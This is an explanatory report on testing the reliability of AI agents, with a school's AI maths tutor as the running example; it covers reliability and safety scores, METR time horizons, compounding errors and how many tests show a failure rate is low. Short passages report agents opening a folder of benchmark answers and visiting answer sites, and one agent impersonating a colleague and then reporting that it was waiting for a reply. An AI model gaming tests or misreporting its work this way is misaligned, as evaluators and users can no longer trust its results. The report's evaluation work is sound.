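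These measures depend on capability more than they seem to. An agent that always claimed 100% confidence would have calibration and Brier scores equal to its accuracy. According to Princeton University's *Provider*, which lists Google's models, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 80.8% of the airline tasks and scored 0.81 for calibration, 0.82 on the Brier measure and 0.52 for discrimination. That is almost what it would have scored by always claiming certainty. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved 59.0% and scored 0.60 for calibration, so nearly all of the improvement in calibration could have come from being right more often. But GPT-5.2 scored 0.73 for calibration with 60% accuracy, which means it expressed some doubt.

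### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. The researchers recommend treating any decline in safety as a reason to stop, regardless of the other scores.

Their safety score is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

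When an agent breaks a rule during a task, the task gets a severity score based on its worst violation. The score is 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64.1% of the airline tasks, with an average severity of 0.70 across those tasks, so its safety score was 1 − 0.641 × 0.70 = 0.55.

The formula is also an average, so it has the problem the researchers wanted to avoid. An agent that commits one high-severity violation in 100 tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits four low-severity violations in 100 tasks. For a tutor, the high-severity violation might be leaking a file about a child's family, while the low-severity violations might be four messages in the wrong tone. A school should ask for the number of violations at each level of severity instead of the combined score.

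Newer models broke far fewer rules than older ones. The most common violation was getting a refund or other amount of money wrong. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, but GPT-5.2's published average severity on airline tasks was 0.625, between medium and high, although it broke a rule in only about 5% of those tasks.

### What two years of new models changed

The study's main finding is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Google's models on GAIA are one example of this slower improvement.

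| Model | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Prompt robustness | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.57 |

Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, the failure rate halved, but the gap between the reliability score and a perfect 1 shrank by less than a fifth. Discrimination, which measures how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, got worse. The newest model in the table has the highest accuracy but the lowest discrimination.

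Most agents handled broken tools and changed data formats well, but they varied widely in how well they handled rewording. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost almost a third of its successes on GAIA when the questions had typos and abbreviations. The researchers suggest that rewording matters less on τ-bench because few sequences of actions are possible there, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a completely different search. An algebra lesson is probably closer to GAIA, since a tutor can explain the same step in many ways.

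Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. The researchers think this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Buying the supplier's most powerful model may therefore improve the average lesson without making lessons more consistent.

The tracker's latest results add GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the two newest Gemini models in the table. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The group had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. Suppliers change models faster than researchers can test them, so a school will often buy one that nobody has tested with this protocol.

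The same update fixed several faults in the test. Agents could open a folder containing the correct GAIA answers and could tell from file names which benchmark they were taking, and some went straight to websites that host the answers. Missing software also made agents fail every task that used a certain kind of spreadsheet. Such faults can make an agent look more or less reliable than it is.

### Criticism of the study

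A review published on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, strongly recommends the paper but objects to several of its choices. The overall score weights its parts equally, although a bank cares much more about broken rules than about varying costs. The paper gives no method for choosing other weights. Both benchmarks are general-purpose, so neither shows how agents behave in medicine or law (or, one could add, in a classroom). The confidence scores rely on the model's self-reports, which can change with the wording of the request.

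The reviewer also points out that a language model rates how severe the violations are, and nobody has established how reliable its ratings are. Rabanser and colleagues list this as a limitation. The reviewer is also concerned that some of the twelve measures may rise and fall together, in which case the average counts the same property twice.

The averaging also weakens the main finding that reliability in general has stalled. Most models already scored close to 1 on handling broken tools and changed formats, which together make up two-ninths of the overall score. Those scores have almost no room to rise, so the overall score would grow slowly even if everything else improved. The averaging doesn't affect the results for single measures, such as the fall in discrimination, and a school should look at those anyway.

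An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, so a more basic objection is that improving accuracy will eventually make agents reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at 100% accuracy, but reply that current agents are well short of that on realistic tasks, and that two agents with the same accuracy can still fail in very different ways. The objection is stronger for a tutor that only does algebra, since a model may get nearly every sum right. But correct sums don't guarantee consistent explanations, and the study didn't test explanations.

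### A repeat test for the tutor

The school can adapt the method without the twelve measures. It picks 40 questions from its own course, with several from each topic, and asks the tutor four versions of each one. Every attempt starts a new session in the app the students will use.

| Version | Example | Attempts | The reply passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | "How do I solve 3(x − 2) = 12?" | 10 | The explanation is correct |
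| Reworded | "Three times the bracket x − 2 makes 12. What's x?" | 5 | The explanation is correct |
| Misspelt | "how do u slove 3(x-2)=12 pls" | 5 | The explanation is correct |
| Wrong premise | "3(x − 2) is 3x − 2, so do I add 2 next?" | 5 | The tutor corrects the mistake before going on |

This produces 1,000 replies. At thirty seconds each, teachers can mark them against the school's list of failures in a little over eight hours, which costs about £250 at the rate used earlier. The school should not show the supplier the questions, given what happened with GAIA's answers.

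Results from the repeated version could be used to divide the work between the tutor and a teacher. If the tutor passes all ten attempts on every question about brackets, that topic is a candidate for unsupervised teaching. The teacher keeps the topics where the tutor always fails and those where, like Tutor B, it gets mixed results. Ten passes are only a first filter, because a tutor that gets a question wrong one time in twenty would still pass all ten attempts about 60% of the time.

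The school divides the tutor's pass rate on reworded or misspelt questions by its pass rate on exact repeats. If the tutor passes 96% of repeats but 84% of misspelt questions, it keeps 87.5% of its accuracy. Students with dyslexia, or with English as a second language, would get four times as many wrong explanations as their classmates, and the overall average would barely show the difference.

The wrong-premise version needs its own pass rate because it requires the tutor to disagree with the student. None of Princeton's rewordings test this, since they all keep the meaning of a valid request. This version may be the most important one for teaching, because students mostly ask for help when they have misunderstood something.

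These tests cover single replies, so the school still has to test whole sessions separately. After a change of model, it should rerun all four versions and compare the results question by question, because an update can raise the average from 94% to 96% and still cause errors on a topic that the tutor used to get right every time.

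## Measuring reliability over long, multi-step work

An AI tutor can answer single questions almost perfectly and still go wrong over a unit or a term, because the chance of at least one error grows with each step. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and nobody corrects mistakes, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ, as with pass^k.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
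|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that must complete 100 steps without an error 99% of the time needs a success rate of 99.99% per step, or one error in 10,000 steps. At 99% per step, it fails almost two times in three.

How much this matters depends on whether later steps build on earlier ones. A sign error the tutor makes on Monday doesn't affect its explanation of angles on Thursday, but a wrong entry in a student's record affects the problems the tutor sets her afterwards. Most research on long tasks concerns software, where a single uncorrected mistake can ruin the final result.

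### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of long work is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and explains the current method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. METR collects tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has about 230, which take a person anything from one second to more than 20 hours.
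2. Skilled contractors do the tasks against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates its length.
3. The agent attempts each task several times, usually six to eight.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the length of the task, and reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve is

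success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/β). An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour if β is 1, but only 15 minutes if β is 0.5.

In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) explains that a 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than a person when they succeed. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent doesn't necessarily have an even chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

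Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on this suite. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The suite has too few long tasks to measure such models well. No task is longer than 30 hours, so a few of the longest tasks largely determine the result. In an analysis of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) found that Opus 4.6's horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes without the public tasks, mainly because the model did very well on a few of them. The confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction.

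Improving a model's record can also shorten its measured horizon. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to fit failures on easy tasks and became steeper.

The human times are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are therefore probably shorter than estimated, which inflates the time horizons of the strongest models.

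The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. Horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, and more recent data suggest about every four.

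METR has since added far longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Anyone who quotes a time horizon should therefore say which task suite it comes from.

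### From 50% to 99%

A school can't use a tutor that fails half the time, so the school would want to know the tutor's time horizon at 99% reliability or higher. METR doesn't publish one. Measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a model that can fill the gap. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that one assumption explained METR's results fairly well: the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, the agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and the half-life is its 50% horizon:

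success rate = 2^(−t/h)

The longest task that the agent completes at success rate p is then h × log₂(1/p), where h is its 50% horizon. With a horizon of 12 hours, about that of Opus 4.6, this gives 3.9 hours at 80%, about 10 minutes at 99% and about 1 minute at 99.9%.

An agent's 80% horizon is a check on this formula. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. With a constant hazard, its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, but the measured horizon was 27 minutes.

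The agent may fail at short tasks more often than a constant hazard predicts, for instance because it makes many of its mistakes at the start, while working out what the task is. The mixture of tasks could have the same effect. If an agent always solves some tasks and never solves others of the same length, its average success rate falls more gradually with task length than a constant hazard predicts.

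Part of the gap may come from the choice of curve used to estimate the horizons. METR found that reasonable alternative curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. At those extremes, Opus 4.5's predicted 80% horizon would fall to 60 minutes and its measured one would rise to 54 minutes. The choice of curve could account for most of the gap, though nobody has shown that it does.

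Ord has since given up the constant hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve, a standard model in which the hazard can rise or fall. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, and k has changed little as models improved. For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard means more failures on short tasks than a constant hazard does.

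| Required success rate | Longest task with constant hazard (k = 1) | Longest task with falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | Under 1 second |

The falling hazard doesn't fully explain Opus 4.5's results either, since k = 0.6 predicts a time horizon of 44 minutes at 80% success. Ord had expected the model to have a much lower k, closer to the human value of about 0.37, but the estimate was similar to those for other agents. He writes that he is puzzled by this and that the data for any one model are noisy.

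Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's own, which fits slightly better. The Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull on theoretical grounds and concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain. METR tested how well different curves predict held-out tasks, but several did about equally well, so the test doesn't settle which curve to use.

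One of the alternatives METR tried caps the success rate at 99.5%, on the assumption that an agent occasionally fails at even the easiest task. METR based the number loosely on research into human slips. If such a cap exists, no task is short enough for the agent to complete it 99.9% of the time.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time a task takes humans. Between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, difficulty for the AIs hardly increased. Cutting a half-hour task down to two minutes might therefore do little to reduce failures, whereas both hazard models predict a large improvement.

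A teacher takes perhaps two minutes to explain a step in algebra. A school can't infer from an agent's 12-hour horizon whether the agent will do two-minute tasks correctly 99% of the time, let alone 99.9%. A supplier who quotes the underlying model's horizon still has to measure how often the tutor fails at tutoring.

### How success falls in long runs

Two preprints from 2026 examine long runs more directly. Neither reports peer review, which METR's original paper has been through.

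Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two set-ups, for 23,392 completed runs. Success on a single attempt in the standard set-up varied with the time that a person would need:

| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | 120 minutes or more |
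|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Average of all ten | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

Short tests can mislead a buyer. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B perform almost equally well on the shortest tasks but are 20 percentage points apart on the longest.

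Khanal and colleagues also conclude that success declines faster than independent errors would produce, because an agent that makes one mistake tends to make more. Their data support this only in part. They treat the 30–120-minute tasks as four times as long as the shortest ones, so if errors were independent, the success rate on the longer tasks would be the short-task rate to the fourth power. This formula predicts 33% for Qwen3 30B, which succeeded 22% of the time. But eight of the ten models did better than the formula predicts at that length. Average success also rose slightly from the second-longest group of tasks to the longest. The steep early drop followed by a levelling-off looks more like Hamilton's falling hazard than an accelerating decline.

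How long a task takes a person was a poor guide to how hard it was for the agents. On a measure that gives credit for partly finished work, scores on software tasks fell from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest, while scores on document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person most of an hour may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length.

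Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, controlled the number of steps directly. The study tested nine models on four artificial tasks, for a total of 10,664 runs. The tasks were keeping account balances, tracking a changing variable, applying a series of edits to a text, and following a hidden chain of links using a tool. In 28 of 36 model-task combinations, the best-fitting curve was pᴴ, where H is the number of steps.

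Success rates fell most sharply on the tool task. Seven of the nine models solved it every time with two links to follow, but with sixteen, none succeeded more than a third of the time. The models included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are old and small by late 2026, so current agents may stay reliable over much longer tasks.

Mittal then tested whether success declined because of the number of steps or the amount of text the model had to process. Shortening the model's history made success fall faster, and putting all the operations into one long prompt made no clear difference to the rate of decline. These results suggest that the number of steps caused the decline, and that a supplier who trims an AI tutor's conversation history to save money could make the tutor less reliable.

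The paper's projections for real work are not usable. The paper multiplies an average success rate of 0.61 per step over eight steps and reports 42% success, but 0.61 to the power of 8 is about 2%.

Findings on the hazard also differ. Hamilton found that it falls, and Mittal's formula uses a constant hazard, but within Mittal's runs it appears to rise, since accuracy per step dropped from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last. These results may be compatible because Hamilton compared tasks of different lengths, while Mittal compared early and late steps of the same run. If a model gets an account balance wrong at step 3, its later balances will be wrong too, even if it makes no new mistakes.

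### Agents that repair their mistakes

The formula pⁿ doesn't account for recovery from mistakes. A programmer who makes a mistake can see a test fail and fix the line, and agents increasingly do the same. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

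If an agent makes a mistake in a share q of its steps and repairs a share r of those mistakes before they do harm, only q(1 − r) of its steps end in a lasting failure. With a mistake in 1% of steps, success over 100 steps rises steeply with the repair rate:

| Mistakes repaired | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

An agent can therefore reach 99% over 100 steps without being 99.99% accurate at each one, if it catches 99 of every 100 mistakes. This is the best argument against treating the compounding formula as a law. Reliability then depends on the repair rate, which in turn depends on whether the agent notices its mistakes.

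In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The original mistake occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the log contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

Noticing a problem didn't help much either. An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the mistake. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief that had caused the trouble. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an earlier saved state would have fixed the problem in only 35 of the 95 runs, because in most of the others the fault was in the plan or the instructions, and the agents would have repeated it.

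They also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

This preprint has no stated peer review either, and no human has yet checked the annotations systematically. A bigger limitation is that the sample contains only failures. It excludes any agent that caught its mistake and finished the job, so the study can show how repair fails but not how often.

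A text search of one set of 58 runs, which doesn't depend on the annotations, found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of them. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A student's message about abuse could plausibly trigger such a filter in a tutor. The school should find out what the student would see if that happened.

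### Splitting the work and voting

Engineers can also avoid long runs by splitting the work into short pieces. Khanal and colleagues call this the most powerful remedy and estimate that it would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 79.8% towards the 92.9% it achieves on the shortest. They didn't test this, and their estimate leaves out compounding. If a long task consists of four short ones and all four must succeed, the chance of success is 0.929 to the power of 4, or 74%, which is lower than the 79.8% for the undivided task.

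Splitting the work helps if something checks each piece before the next one starts. Suppose the check catches every failed piece and the agent gets one more try at it, with the same chance of success. Each piece then succeeds 99.5% of the time, and all four succeed 98% of the time.

Voting can replace the check. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs one disc at a time. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked a small language model for one move at a time, sampled several answers, and accepted a move once it led the alternatives by a fixed number of votes. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

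The reason is simple arithmetic. If each vote is right with probability p, the votes are independent, and all the wrong votes agree with each other (the worst case), then the first answer to lead by m votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^m)

A model that is right 90% of the time becomes right 99.86% of the time if the winning answer must lead by three votes, and 99.998% if it must lead by five. But a model that is right only 40% of the time drops to 23% with a three-vote lead, because voting favors whichever answer the model gives more often.

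The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the researchers gave the model the strategy, each move depends only on the current position, and identical moves are easy to recognise as the same answer. Some steps in tutoring are similar. For example, a majority vote across five runs of a model can check whether x = 6 solves 3(x − 2) = 12, although substituting 6 into the equation takes less computation and is safer.

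Five explanations of why the bracket comes first will all be worded differently, so the supplier can't take a majority vote among them in the same way. It could use another model to pick the best one, but the result would depend on that model's judgement of teaching, which nobody can check by substitution. Voting also can't correct errors that every attempt shares, such as Tutor A's errors on inequalities.

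### What this means for a term of tutoring

A term of tutoring consists mostly of short tasks. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Similarly, most of the example tutor's roughly 33 sessions per student per term could each go to a different tutor. For explanations and feedback, the school needs to know the failure rate on short tasks, and the length of the term only determines how many failures there will be.

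Keeping a record of each student, however, is long, multi-step work. The record builds up from session to session, and the tutor uses it to choose problems and decide when to move on. Suppose the tutor makes a harmful mistake in a student's record in 0.5% of sessions. If it never corrects these mistakes, about 15% of the 500 students, or 76, will have one in their record by the end of the term. If it promptly corrects 90% of them, about 8 students will.

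Nobody knows the real correction rate, and software research can't supply it. A programming agent can see from a failing test that its code is wrong. The equivalent evidence for a tutor is that a student keeps getting bracket problems wrong although her record shows that she has mastered them. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents usually had contradictory evidence like this and ignored it. A student may also guess correctly, copy an answer or stop trying, which leaves the tutor with misleading evidence.

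Keeping notes may even make an AI tutor less reliable. Khanal and colleagues gave their agents a notepad and showed the model its contents at every step. On tasks of 30 minutes or more, the notepad made six of the ten models perform worse and helped none. A better-designed student record might well do better, but a supplier shouldn't assume that more memory improves teaching.

The time horizons carry over poorly to other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different absolute horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The agents METR tested also did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

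The November update suggests that judgement is still a weakness for models. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judging whether a student has understood something is probably closer to these tasks than to fixing a bug.

Even within software, real work may be harder for agents than the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures released by OpenAI and Google to argue that agents' horizons on those companies' own work are much shorter than benchmarks imply. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less detail.

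A school can directly test whether the tutor corrects errors over several sessions by planting mistakes in student records. It could create 20 fictional students, 10 whose records wrongly show they have mastered brackets and 10 whose records wrongly show they can't do fractions. Teachers, or a script they have checked, then play each student for five sessions of 10 messages and answer in ways that contradict the record. This takes 1,000 messages, about as many as the repeat test. The school counts how many records the tutor corrects and how many sessions each correction takes.

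If the tutor is still setting the wrong problems in the fifth session, the supplier could have it begin each session with two or three questions on earlier topics and update the record from the answers. The school should then run the test again with new students, since the tutor may ask the questions but not update the record.

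## How much testing shows that a failure rate is low

If a tutor completes a test without a failure, its failure rate is probably below some limit, and the longer the test, the lower the limit. The example school's thresholds range from 0.6% of messages for factual errors down to one session in 50,000 for actions outside the tutor's permissions, so a test long enough to check one threshold can be far too short for another.

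### The rule of three

Suppose a tutor fails on a share p of messages, and each message is independent of the rest. The chance that n messages contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

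p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three states that after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that no patient had died in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above about 3% with 95% confidence, but can't rule out a rate of 2%.

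*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in five UK schools in which human tutors checked every message that an AI tutor drafted. The researchers reported no harmful messages among 3,617, so the upper bound on the rate of harmful messages is 3/3,617, or 0.083%. At that rate, the example school's tutor would send about 410 harmful messages a year. The true number may well be zero, but the trial was too short to show that.

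The trial also found five factual errors, a rate of 0.14%. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.04% to 0.32%, or about 220 to 1,600 errors a year in the example school. Even the top of that range is below the school's 0.6% threshold. For severe failures, the upper bound of 0.083% is more than 250 times the cost formula's threshold of about 3 in a million, so the trial can't show that they are rare enough.

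As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the 95% means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a clean test would happen at most 5% of the time. If a district tests 20 tutors with failure rates just above the bound, it should expect about one of them to pass. People often misread the 95% as the chance that a particular tutor is good enough.

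### How many messages to test

Rearranging the rule gives the length of the test, n = 3/p. The 3 becomes 4.7 if the test finds one failure and 6.3 if it finds two. The costs below are based on an assumed £0.25 to mark each message, the same as to review one.

| Failure rate to rule out | Messages, no failures | Messages, one failure | Messages, two failures | Cost of marking a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
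| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 | £75 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 | £750 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 | £7,500 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 | £75,000 |

Showing that a failure rate is no higher than 3 in a million takes about a million messages without a failure. The example school would need two years to produce that many messages and £250,000 to mark them. Showing that the agent meets the school's limit on actions outside its permissions takes 150,000 sessions without such an action, or three years. To show that the agent misses no more than 0.5% of disclosures, the school needs about 600 test disclosures without a miss. Real students would take 30 years to make that many disclosures, so the school has to write the test ones.

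Before testing starts, the school should fix the length of the test and the number of failures it will allow. A tutor whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of finishing the test without a failure. If the supplier can repeat the test and report only the best result, the chance of at least one run without a failure rises above 50% with 14 attempts.

A test that allows no failures also rejects a lot of good tutors. If the limit is 0.1% and a tutor's true failure rate is half that, the tutor will get through 3,000 messages without a failure only 22% of the time. To pass nine times in ten, its failure rate would have to be almost 30 times lower than the limit. A longer test that allows some failures is fairer. With 20,000 messages and up to 12 failures allowed, a tutor at the limit still passes less than 5% of the time, but a tutor at half the limit passes 79% of the time.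 Marking the longer test costs £5,000 instead of £750.

If the threshold is the teachers' failure rate, the school has to estimate the tutor's rate and the teachers' rate by the same method. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that people who use the rule of three to compare options may mix methods. A school would do this if it compared the tutor's upper bound with the teachers' observed rate. A tutor with no failures in 300 messages would then look worse than teachers who failed twice in 300, because the tutor's upper bound is 1% and the teachers' observed rate is 0.67%.

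### Messages that fail together

The rule of three assumes that messages are independent, but messages in one session come from the same student, usually concern the same topic, and follow from what the tutor has already said.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists reasons why software failures cluster, and each has an equivalent in tutoring. Inputs can enter an area that the software handles badly and stay there, as when a student spends a whole session on inequalities. One failure can corrupt the software's internal state and cause the next, as when a wrong entry in a student's record leads to another mistake. Conditions can also get steadily harder, for instance when a frustrated student's messages get shorter and vaguer.

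Survey statisticians correct for such clustering with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of messages in a session, and r, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike those messages are. It is 0 when messages from the same session are no more alike than messages from different sessions, and 1 when each session is either entirely good or entirely bad. Dividing the number of messages by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent messages that would provide the same information.

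In the UK trial, sessions averaged about eight messages. If r was 0.2, the design effect would be 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4, and the 3,617 messages would give only as much information as about 1,500 independent ones. The upper bound on the rate of harmful messages would then rise from 0.083% to 0.2%, or about 1,000 harmful messages a year in the example school.

Nobody can calculate r for harmful messages from a trial that found none, so the 0.2 is a guess. A cautious reader can take r as 1 and count sessions instead of messages. The trial analysed 467 sessions with the AI tutor, which gives an upper bound of 0.64% of sessions. If the risk depends mostly on the student, the sample is at most 74 students, and the bound is about 4% of students, or 20 of the example school's 500.

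Clustering also limits what the school can conclude from the repeat test described earlier, with 40 questions and 25 attempts at each. With r at 0.2, the design effect is 5.8, so the 1,000 replies give only about as much information as 170 independent ones. Even if no reply failed, the school could conclude only that the failure rate is below about 1.7%, which is nearly three times the threshold for factual errors. To estimate the overall failure rate, the school should ask 1,000 different questions once each.

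If an assessor seriously doubts that tests are independent, more testing can reduce the confidence that the results justify. Salako and Zhao found cases in which a run without failures justifies less confidence than a run with a few. A very reliable system produces a long run without failures, but so does an unreliable system that hasn't yet entered the area where it fails. A few isolated failures would be evidence against the second explanation. A school faces this problem if it tests a tutor for weeks on brackets and never reaches inequalities.

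### Rates too low to test

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much one can learn from software that has never failed. Suppose it has run for a time t without a failure, and the observer knows nothing else about it. The chance that it runs for a further time s is then

t/(t + s)

Software that has run for one year without failure therefore has an even chance of running for a second. To be 95% sure of another year without failure, the observer would need to have seen 19 already. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, roughly the aviation requirement, the software would first have to run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

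Finding and fixing faults has a similar limit. In one command and control system they describe, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Common faults show up first, so the remaining ones are rare and each repair helps less. They cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. One school would never see such a fault, but 1,000 schools running the same software all the time would together see it about once every five years.

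*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) does the same kind of calculation for driverless cars. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

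The 275-million-mile figure applies only if nobody dies. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same fleet. Crashes and injuries are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to test for them if none occur. Similarly, schools can test an AI agent's algebra in an afternoon, but the failures they fear most are too rare to test for that quickly.

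Regulators have long known about this problem. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest level, but another part notes that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be that reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs greater reliability must have separate protection.

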